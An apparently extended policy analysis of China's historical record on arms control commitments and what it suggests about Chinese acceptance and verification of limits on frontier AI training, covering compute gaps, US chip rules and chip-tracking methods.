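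The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* explains that the MTCR is only a set of guidelines, so the transfers violated China's own pledges and American law but no treaty. The missile record is therefore evidence of how China treats political promises. It gives reason not to rely on another summit statement about AI, but it doesn't show whether China would treat a ratified treaty the same way.

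### How much did American pressure achieve?

Medeiros later published a book on the subject, *Reluctant Restraint* (2007). His main conclusion, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of the same title, is that American diplomacy played a "significant and enduring role" in changing China's behaviour. In his earlier thesis, he argues that American pressure worked much better on nuclear exports than on missiles. China came to accept that the spread of nuclear weapons threatened its own security, but it never fully accepted that missiles were especially dangerous. Sha Zukang, one of its leading arms control diplomats, called the missile "a rather innocent sort of weapon" as late as 1999.

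His case for American influence rests largely on timing. China made its main promises on missile exports during or just after negotiations with Washington, usually when Beijing wanted something that only Washington could provide. In 1988 it wanted military cooperation and civilian technology, in 1991 an end to its isolation, in 1997 a successful summit, and in 2000 a good start with the next president. When relations were bad, as in 1993 and 1999, China responded to sanctions and protests with complaints or more exports.

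But sales of complete missiles might have fallen even without American pressure. Demand for Chinese weapons fell after they performed badly for Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War and cheap Russian arms flooded the market. The Chinese government capped profits on arms exports at 5 percent, and many military companies moved into property and hotels. Launching a satellite earned $15 million to $30 million and caused less diplomatic trouble than selling arms, though the United States partly created that incentive, since most of the early satellites were American.

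American pressure also led Chinese officials to see missile restraint as a favour they could withdraw, because Washington negotiated each promise as a deal between the two countries. They argued that if the United States could interpret its promises on Taiwan loosely, China could do the same with the MTCR. Beijing might likewise back out of a binding AI limit if it had agreed to it mainly to improve relations with Washington, since those relations could worsen for reasons unrelated to AI.

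Some of China's broken promises may also reflect weak control over its companies. In the 1980s, several state and military firms competed for foreign missile contracts, and Deng Xiaoping's son-in-law managed Poly-Technologies for many years. The government did not set up a high-level group to approve arms exports until September 1989. Beijing has far stronger controls today, but China's technology companies are powerful and have large commercial interests.

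The American negotiators Carlucci and Baker made the problem worse by presenting China's vague promises as firm ones. Congress therefore expected more than China had agreed to and then accused it of cheating. China exploited whatever the text left open, including the range of the M-11, the annex and the older contracts. A compute threshold like those in Scher and colleagues' draft would invite similar disputes. A company might split a prohibited training run into two smaller ones and claim that each was legal. The 1994 missile agreement suggests defining the limit by what the whole system can do instead of by what its maker declares.

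### No first use and the small arsenal

China has been more consistent about limits it set for itself. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, "at any time or under any circumstances". It has repeated the promise ever since and has called for a treaty binding all nuclear powers to do the same. Russia agreed to a mutual pledge with China in 1994. The United States has refused, partly because it wants allies such as Japan to believe it might use nuclear weapons to defend them.

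Inspectors can't verify a promise about what a government will do in a war, but the country's forces can make the promise more or less believable. For decades, China's forces made its promise fairly believable. China had too few warheads to disarm the United States or the Soviet Union in a first strike, and it stored most of them apart from their missiles. According to China Books Review, Mao thought it pointless for China to compete with the superpowers in numbers, like "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". Chinese leaders were content as long as an enemy couldn't be sure of destroying every Chinese missile before one got through.

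China kept its stockpile between 200 and 300 warheads from the mid-1990s to 2015, even though its economy grew enormously and it could have afforded many more. That choice is some of the best evidence that Beijing can hold back in a core military technology, although nobody had asked it to and it could change its mind without breaking an agreement. China Books Review describes the old doctrine weakening as China became rich and powerful, which fits the alternative explanation that poverty had kept the arsenal small, but the stockpile stayed in that range through about twenty years of growth.

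China did change its mind and has expanded its arsenal. The latest estimate puts its stockpile at about 620 warheads in 2026, more than twice the 2015 figure. In 2021, researchers studying satellite photographs found roughly 300 new missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts. American officials have projected 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would require China to add about 95 a year. An earlier Pentagon projection was 1,500 by 2035. The published estimate rose by only about 20 between 2025 and 2026, but outsiders are guessing from photographs and estimates of nuclear material, so one year's change doesn't mean much.

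The United States and Russia still have far more nuclear warheads than China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives each of them more than 5,000, against a little over 600 for China. The US and Russian figures include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Excluding those, each of the two has roughly 4,000 warheads available to its armed forces, six to seven times as many as China.

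American missile defence is one likely reason for the build-up. It worried Chinese experts as early as the 1980s, when China had only two missiles that could reach the American mainland. An internal Chinese analysis from 1985, which Medeiros describes, concluded that decoys and better protection for existing missiles would be cheaper than multiple warheads, because China had so few missiles to put them on. China now has many more missiles, and Trump plans a national missile defence system called the "Golden Dome". If the system could stop a few dozen warheads, a small Chinese force that survived an attack might no longer be a deterrent.

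China is probably not expanding its arsenal only in response to missile defence, since a larger arsenal could also discourage the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan. China is also thought to be preparing some of its forces to launch as soon as its sensors detect an incoming attack. It could say that such a launch is still a response and therefore consistent with its pledge of no first use. But if the warning were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first by mistake. Changes in China's forces have therefore made the pledge less reassuring, even though its wording is the same.

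### China's refusal to negotiate numbers

In 2019 the first Trump administration began asking China to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. It wanted to replace or expand New START, which limited the two larger nuclear powers to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. China refused repeatedly. Its senior arms control official, Fu Cong, said in July 2020 that China would be happy to take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. The United States and Russia extended the treaty without China in 2021.

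China agreed to discuss nuclear weapons with the Biden administration in November 2023, but the two sides held only one meeting. In July 2024 Beijing suspended the talks because the United States was selling arms to Taiwan. The talks concerned ways of reducing the risk of nuclear war, so by suspending them in protest China gave up something that would have benefited it too. Taiwan had also been the main obstacle in the missile negotiations of the 1990s.

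The arms control white paper of November 2025 repeated China's position that the countries with the largest arsenals, the United States and Russia, have a "special and primary responsibility" to make drastic, verifiable and legally binding cuts. China will not accept a binding and verified limit on its own forces. It says that it keeps them at the minimum level its security requires, but it has never published how many warheads that is.

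New START expired in February 2026, leaving no binding limit on the US, Russian or Chinese nuclear arsenals. Trump said he wanted a better agreement that included China. Before November's Shenzhen summit, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) predicted that he would be disappointed because the three governments wanted incompatible things.

The prediction was mostly right. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. The joint statement included no steps towards limiting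 anyone's weapons. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, told AP that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

Two details suggest that China's position may be softening. Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, as China always does, but left out the usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate, though one omission in a short statement may mean nothing. Trump also told Fox News that morning that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and he described the Chinese reply as an offer to stop if the United States cut its own arsenal by 2,000.

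If Trump reported this accurately, Beijing has set a condition that is much easier for the United States to meet than Fu Cong's in 2020. A cut of 2,000 from the roughly 3,700 warheads in the American military stockpile would leave the United States with almost three times as many as China, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. The United States would give up even less if retired warheads counted, since it already plans to dismantle more than a thousand of them. Trump called the cut "a hard thing" for him. But China has not confirmed the exchange, Trump often speaks loosely about negotiations, and he did not say how anyone would check that China had stopped.

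### Must the largest arsenals shrink first?

Beijing's argument is strongest against a freeze. If all three countries stopped building now, the United States and Russia would keep their advantage permanently, and China would have to open its smaller and more vulnerable force to inspection. The Soviet Union made the same objection when it was behind. It rejected President Lyndon Johnson's January 1964 proposal for a verified freeze on long-range missiles and bombers because the freeze would have preserved American superiority. The Soviet Union signed its first agreement limiting long-range missiles in 1972, when it had more land-based ones than the United States.

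China's conditions have shifted, however. In 1982 it told the United Nations that the other nuclear powers should join in if the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half. The two countries have since cut their combined total by about four-fifths, well beyond the half China specified, though they did not meet its condition that they stop improving their weapons. In later statements, China has asked for "drastic" cuts without giving a figure, so an American official could fairly suspect that no cut would be deep enough.

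The build-up weakens the Chinese argument further. Beijing says that the larger powers must reduce first, but its new silos give American politicians a reason not to. In 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress advised the United States to prepare for the possibility of a larger nuclear force, because it might have to deter China and Russia at the same time. China can reply that American missile defences forced it to build, and part of the growth may well be defensive. But outsiders do not know how many warheads China considers enough, so they cannot tell when a defensive build-up becomes a bid for equality.

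China's smaller arsenal also justifies less than Beijing claims. It is a good reason to refuse equal percentage cuts, but a weaker one to refuse to exchange basic information or give regular notice of missile tests, since neither would lock in a lower level for China's forces. China and Russia have notified each other of ballistic missile launches since 2009, so Beijing does not object to such measures in principle. The United States has no comparable standing arrangement with China.

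### The nearest precedent for AI

This refusal may be a better guide to China's response on frontier AI than its actions on testing, chemical weapons or missile exports. Limits on missile exports reduced China's revenue and influence abroad but did not restrict its own forces. A limit on its nuclear arsenal would restrict a technology that its leaders consider essential to national survival, while the United States is ahead. American proposals for an AI slowdown would do the same, and they also depend on counting and inspecting what China has.

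If China followed that precedent, it would reject a cap while it was behind, offer general promises about use, and ask the leader to give something up first. Its record on military AI already looks similar, since it has made a pledge on human control of nuclear weapons but accepted no limit on development. The Soviet case suggests that serious bargaining might begin once China had nearly caught up. In nuclear weapons, that could happen in the 2030s. The Pentagon's older projection put China's total stockpile in 2035 close to the number of long-range warheads that New START allowed each side to deploy.

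AI differs from nuclear weapons in some ways that could make China more willing to accept limits. An equal cap on AI training would hold both countries to the same limit, while a freeze on warheads would leave the United States with several thousand more than China. China can also tolerate being behind in nuclear weapons, because a few surviving missiles could still destroy American cities. Nobody knows whether the second-best AI would offer comparable protection, and a Chinese government that doubted it might concede more to stop the leading country. A warhead in a Chinese silo threatens China only if someone launches it by mistake or without orders. If Chinese leaders came to believe that a sufficiently advanced model could escape their control, they would have a reason to limit their own programme that they have never had with nuclear weapons.

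## What explains when China accepts a limit, and where does frontier AI fall?

China has refused limits that threatened its nuclear deterrent and accepted limits on weapons it could do without. The 1996 test ban falls in between. A limit on frontier AI would be closer to those it refused, because China's leaders think they need the technology. But an equal cap on training would hold back American companies more than Chinese ones.

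### The six cases side by side

| Limit | China's position | Military cost | Same terms for all? | Inspection | Pressure or reward | Decision | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | No bomb; rivals had done hundreds of tests | Very high | On paper only | None | Superpower pressure, no reward | Refused | Not bound; last atmospheric test in 1980 |
| Biological weapons (BWC) | Unclear | Low | Yes | None | Little of either | Joined 1984 | Disputed and unchecked |
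| Test ban, 1996 (CTBT) | 45 tests; US 1,030 | Moderate | Yes, but it protected the American lead | Yes, once in force | Strong diplomatic pressure | Signed, not ratified | No admitted test; US alleges one in 2020 |
| Chemical weapons (CWC) | Small programme; US and Russia held about 70,000 tonnes | Low | Yes, and rivals gave up more | Yes | Trade ban on outsiders; claim against Japan | Ratified 1997 | Good at declared plants, small disputes |
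| Missile exports | Outside the group that wrote the rules | Low, but costly in money and influence | No | None | US sanctions and satellite deals | Promises, 1988–2000 | Partial |
| Its own arsenal | About 620 warheads; US and Russia about 4,000 each | High | A freeze would keep the gap | Yes | US requests, no firm offer | Refused | Not bound; growing since 2015 |

Inspection explains less of this than one might expect. China refused the 1963 treaty, which had no inspectors, and ratified the chemical convention, which has the most intrusive inspection system of the six. China does dislike inspectors, but it has accepted them when the weapon mattered little and other countries had to be inspected too.

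### Four explanations and the cases they miss

The simplest explanation is that China accepts limits that require it to give up little. That fits both refusals and the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, but it explains the timing poorly, because biological weapons were no more useful to China in 1972, when the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, than in 1984, when China joined. It also wrongly predicts China's behavior on missile exports unless lost revenue counts, since selling fewer missiles to Pakistan would not have weakened China's own forces.

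Many Chinese specialists thought the 1996 nuclear test ban was a real sacrifice, while a sceptic can say that China had already finished its important tests. If analysts estimate how much China gives up only after they know what it decided, a theory that explains its decisions by the size of the sacrifice can never be proved wrong.

A fear of isolation explains timing better. In *Social States*, Johnston followed Chinese diplomats through the Conference on Disarmament, the test ban talks, the Convention on Conventional Weapons and the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asian security dialogue. He concluded that China accepted more constraining commitments as its officials dealt more with foreign counterparts. This fits China's record of joining very little in the 1960s and a great deal in the 1990s. It is even consistent with the refusal in 1963, because China was outside the United Nations and had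 quarrelled with both superpowers, so it had little standing to lose.

The theory explains China's nuclear arsenal less well. Chinese diplomats have spent over forty years in arms control forums, and Beijing still won't negotiate numbers. Perhaps refusing draws little disapproval because many developing countries agree that the United States and Russia should cut first. The theory also has difficulty explaining landmines. About 160 countries belong to the 1997 Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but China has stayed out and accepted only the weaker rules of the Convention on Conventional Weapons. The United States, Russia and India stayed out as well. Disapproval probably works best when China would otherwise be almost the only major power refusing a limit.

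Bargains and sanctions explain China's missile promises well. They also partly explain why it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricted trade with countries outside it. They can't explain why China joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which offered no reward, or why it kept its nuclear arsenal small for decades when no one offered it anything in return. The missile record suggests that when China makes a promise in exchange for benefits, it keeps that promise only while it values its relationship with the country providing them.

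Other scholars emphasise learning. From the late 1980s, Chinese weapon scientists met American ones regularly through the US National Academy of Sciences, and some younger physicists studied arms control abroad. So by the 1990s, China had people who could argue in detail about seismic stations and inspection rules. But expertise doesn't always lead to restraint. Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min understood better than almost anyone in China what a test ban would do, and they used that knowledge in 1986 to recommend faster testing. China also has far more arms control experts today than it had in 1996, yet its arsenal is growing.

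A combination of explanations fits the table better than any single one. China did not accept any limit that threatened its ability to build a nuclear deterrent or to retaliate after an attack. When a limit did not threaten that ability, reputation, pressure and reward seem to have influenced when China signed and how closely it complied.

### Why six cases prove little

With seven features and only six cases, many other combinations would fit just as well. Some of the cases are also not independent tests, because China signed the chemical convention and the test ban and made most of its missile promises in the 1990s, under the same leaders and often through the same diplomats.

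China's circumstances at the time explain its acceptances about as well as the four explanations above. Every acceptance in the table came between 1984 and 2000, when China was fairly poor, was opening its economy and needed foreign goodwill. If those circumstances were the real cause, the acceptances are weak evidence about Xi's China, which is richer and already faces American technology controls. Xi's government did join the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, a year after Trump withdrew American support for it. But that treaty governs sales of conventional weapons, and joining was an easy way to look more responsible than Washington.

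The table also has no case in which China was ahead, and none in which the technology changed as fast as AI does.

### The Montreal Protocol

Finke points out that the danger from AI resembles that of nuclear or biological weapons, but that limits on AI, like environmental rules, would mean giving up economic benefits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is therefore a useful check on the arms control cases. It restricted ordinary companies making a profitable product.

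China at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. It joined in 1991, after the members had agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay to phase out these chemicals. The protocol also gave those countries ten extra years and restricted trade with non-members. China officially ended nearly all production of CFCs, the main chemicals concerned, in 2007, more than two years early.

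In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual world emissions of CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found foam companies in ten Chinese provinces that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues, also in *Nature*, used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. The region's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

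The emissions fell quickly after the publicity. Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported in 2021 that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, less than its average of 7,200 tonnes a year before the increase. In a companion paper, Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000.

No public evidence suggests that Beijing approved the illegal production. More likely, small factories did it to save money and local officials didn't stop them. Chinese officials at first said that the quantities their inspectors had found were too small to explain the measurements, but the government also tightened enforcement, which seems to have worked. So China can correct a breach when outsiders have good evidence and the offenders don't matter much to the state, but a leading AI company would matter a great deal. The illegal production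 also lasted about five years before anyone located it, which would be a very long delay in AI.

In 2021 China accepted the Kigali Amendment, which extends the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, the greenhouse gases that replaced many ozone-destroying chemicals. China is the largest producer of HFCs, so this is the best evidence that Xi's government will accept a binding limit on a major industry. The terms were generous, letting China cut HFCs later than rich countries, and manufacturers could switch to other chemicals. A company that wants a more capable general-purpose model has no equally good substitute for training one.

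### How far behind is China?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of model ability. In its data, which end in December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored about 145, slightly below OpenAI's o3 from April.

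The gap may have narrowed in 2026. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the strongest of them are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models did as well on tests of hacking skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. It was somewhat longer on extended attacks against simulated networks, which are probably closer to real hacking.

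Chinese models now score close to American ones on public tests, and some analysts think China has already caught up. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which a testing firm ranked behind only two recent American models. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, then wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". But rankings of released models leave out any models American companies have built but not released, and a small difference in test scores can represent several months of work.

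Part of China's speed comes from distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that safeguards OpenAI and Anthropic introduced against distillation have slowed Chinese laboratories. A company that learns from the leader's answers can follow closely without being able to lead, so a short gap doesn't show that China would soon overtake the United States if American development stopped. Chinese progress might also slow if American companies kept their best models private.

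### Computing power and the November 2026 chip rule

China is further behind the United States in computing power than in the quality of its models. Epoch AI found in an October analysis, summarised by Yam News (2026), that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the chips but about 10 percent of the performance, because many of its chips are weaker. Epoch AI reports separately that five American companies owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025.

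Chinese figures put China's share higher. Li (2026) reports in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share of world computing capacity at 21 percent and the United States' at 46 percent, and expected China's to reach 30 percent by 2030. He was speaking of computing capacity in general, so his figures and Epoch AI's probably measure different things. Epoch AI's totals may also understate what Chinese companies can use, because they count computing power the companies own and leave out what they rent abroad.

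China's domestic chips won't close the gap soon. Huawei has overtaken the American company Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power inside China, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The site has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

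Renting chips abroad has been one way around this shortage, but the United States has now restricted it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million on an official scale of chip performance. Data centres that already provide this much to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

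An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800 on that scale, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, that many chips could train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in about seven weeks. The same chips would need around twenty years to match Epoch AI's rough estimate of the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model. The rule therefore still lets Chinese companies train models like those of two years ago, but makes it much harder for them to train frontier models on rented chips.

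The early effects look substantial, though the evidence comes from unnamed sources in press reports. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but better safeguards against distillation have already delayed it, and the new rule could push it into 2027. But in the same month Z.ai released a smaller model that it says performs like models about three times its size. If that is accurate, efficient design can make up for some of the lost computing power.

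The rule is officially meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing chip restrictions. It came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent is also one of the main American negotiators on AI, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese officials could easily conclude that Washington is offering guardrails while trying to hold China back.

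### What Beijing wants AI for

Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy than on building superintelligence. In written testimony to the US House committee on China, the researcher Kyle Chan says Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves factories, hospitals, laboratories and government services, rather than AGI, meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all mental work. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The current five-year plan includes a network to connect the country's computing centres.

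If Chan is right, a cap on new training that left existing models alone would hurt China's plans less than Americans might suppose. A hospital just starting to use AI can benefit from existing models for years, and China has good ones that anyone can download. But this emphasis on adoption may partly reflect the chip shortage, since a government that lacks the chips for the largest training runs has reason to say it doesn't need them. Some companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence.

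Military use makes a limit harder for China to accept. Chan notes that China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for defence and attack, and the People's Liberation Army expects future wars to be "intelligentised". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay critical of American chip controls, argues, however, that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian, with few or no military links. American officials have disputed this in the case of DeepSeek. Such links may not matter much for open-weight models, because an army can download them without a contract.

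The more companies a limit covers, the more chances there are for one to cheat, as the foam makers did. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of capable Chinese ones.

### The row for frontier AI

| Feature | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| China's position | Roughly four to seven months behind, with about a tenth of the computing power | Test ban, 1996 |
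| Military cost | Uncertain, possibly very high | Its own arsenal |
| Same terms for all? | An equal training cap would be; existing models and chips would stay unequal | Test ban, 1996 |
| Inspection | Needed, at valuable commercial sites | Chemical weapons |
| Pressure or reward | Chip controls, with no offer to lift them | Missile exports |
| Decision | No formal American offer; hostile reply to the 2026 slowdown calls | None |

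Whether China accepts a limit depends a good deal on relative gains, meaning what it wins or loses compared with its rivals. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that the American model Grok 4 took over thirty times as much computation to train as the Chinese model Qwen3-Max. If that is right, a cap set between the two would have blocked Grok 4 but not Qwen3-Max. In that respect an AI cap resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which China's rivals gave up more than it did. But American companies would still have better models and many more chips to run them on. If running existing models at great scale is enough to win wars or speed up research, an equal cap on training would leave China well behind.

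Ozone loss, like a loss of control over AI, harms the country that causes it, and China agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. But by the time it joined the Montreal Protocol, scientists had measured the ozone hole and explained its cause. Chinese leaders have seen no evidence this definite that AI could escape human control, and most of the warnings come from their competitors.

### Which rungs resemble what China accepted?

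Talks and incident notices about AI would most easily fit the kinds of commitments China already accepts. China notifies Russia of missile launches and files yearly declarations on its biological laboratories. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* lists aims that would benefit both China and the United States, including reducing the risk of war and keeping weapons from terrorists, and neither country has to fall behind to pursue them.

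Limits on use resemble the no-first-use pledge, which China made without inspection and has repeated for sixty years. Parallel domestic rules resemble the missile export regulations of 2002, which China wrote itself and published when it chose. Other governments then complained about how China enforced them. Given this record, China would probably accept both kinds of commitment, but other countries would have trouble telling how well it kept them.

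Mutual limits on training could resemble either kind of case, depending on the ceiling. A ceiling above what Chinese companies have already done would be like the 1996 test ban, which China signed after finishing its most urgent tests. A lower one, such as Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, would ban training runs as large as some that several Chinese companies have already completed, and would look to Beijing more like a freeze on its arsenal. A schedule that gave China extra time, or access to chips in return, would follow the model of the Montreal Protocol, but it would also require the United States to help its main rival catch up.

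A verified halt most resembles the limits China refused, the 1963 test ban and a cap on its arsenal. The comparison with 1963 overstates China's reason to refuse in one respect, because China had no bomb then, while today it has models good enough for most of what AI Plus requires.

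## Could an AI limit be verified in China?

Inspectors could probably catch a very large forbidden training run in China if Beijing let them into its data centres. They would struggle to find smaller runs, and research into better algorithms leaves even fewer traces. Most of the devices that could show what a chip is doing without exposing company secrets are still prototypes.

To enforce a compute threshold, outsiders would have to infer the size of a training run from how many advanced chips China has, where they are and what they are used for. Use is the hardest to establish, because companies use the same chips to train new models and to run finished ones. A company with a large cluster could say it was only answering customers' questions.

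| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | New chips that disappear after leaving the factory | Older and smuggled chips | Possible soon, if chipmakers cooperate |
| Satellites and power records | Sites with about 10,000 H100s or more | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is doing | In use |
| On-site inspection | Missing chips at declared sites | Undeclared sites | Possible now |
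| Devices on or beside chips | Forbidden training on known chips | Chips without the devices | Mostly pilots |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects that involve many people | Small, loyal teams | Possible now, with uncertain results |

### Counting chips and finding data centres

A register would give every advanced chip a number at the factory, and owners would report each sale or move. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

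Chips already in use are harder to trace. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Paper records help less once chips reach small resellers, who can forge documents or hide behind shell companies.

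Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes, and need cooling towers that look out of place on a building small enough to house them. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

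Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre uses power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. China's grid companies are state-owned, so a government that wanted to hide a data centre could also alter its electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end of that range would be hard to hide.

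### How many chips would it take to cheat?

Suppose somebody trains a model in secret on H100s for 100 days without interruption. Assume that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the speed Scher and colleagues use in their draft treaty, and draws one kilowatt. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each chip completes 8.64 × 10²¹ operations. Crossing a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take

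10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10²¹) ≈ 11,600 chips,

which would draw about 12 megawatts. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. Published proposals would ban training above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | How visible the site would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 116 | 0.12 MW | Almost invisible from outside |
| 10²⁵ | 1,160 | 1.2 MW | Easy to mistake for an ordinary commercial building |
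| 10²⁶ | 11,600 | 12 MW | Satellites would probably find it unless someone disguised it |
| 10²⁷ | 116,000 | 116 MW | Very hard to hide |

These figures are rough. Cooling and other equipment could raise power use by half, while newer chips do more computation per watt. A developer evading the limit could also use fewer chips over a longer period. A 10²⁶ FLOP run spread over a year needs only about 3,200 H100s and 3.2 megawatts, below the size that satellites reliably detect. The chips could also be split among several buildings, since developers are getting better at training one model across separate sites.

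A stricter limit is therefore easier to break in secret. Enforcing the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose would require finding clusters that look like ordinary buildings in satellite images, so their plan depends on tracking almost every chip. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to check, but it would allow training runs about thirty times as large as the one behind DeepSeek's V3.

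### Inspectors, devices and witnesses

Governments could start physical inspections almost immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none left. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this as highly effective but expensive.

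A determined cheat can still fool inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the smugglers replaced the missing servers with dummies with copied labels and serial numbers, and one of the accused posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Inspectors can guard against these tricks by switching machines on and checking people's credentials, but a government could stage a far more convincing deception than three smugglers could.

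Counting chips also doesn't show what they are computing. Engineers are working on several kinds of device that might help:

- Location checks. A chip answers a signal from trusted servers, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is. Avellar and Grunewald think exporters could introduce this within about a year. It doesn't work while a chip sits unplugged in a warehouse, and somebody who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.
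- Limits on use. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes chips that stop working without a current licence, and others that can't join a large cluster. Scher and Thiergart favour slowing the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently.
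- Records of use. A network tap copies the data passing between chips. Inspectors then repeat a sample of the declared work elsewhere and compare the results, while power meters help show whether the chips did anything else. The repeat runs need a data centre that both countries trust not to leak secrets.

The last kind could allow ordinary AI services to continue under a treaty, but it is the furthest from use. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a company that builds these tools, describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200s and tests at the start-up Lucid Computing. In those tests, a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its failures and successes. Monitoring thousands of chips that belong to a hostile government would be much harder than running tests on a few racks.

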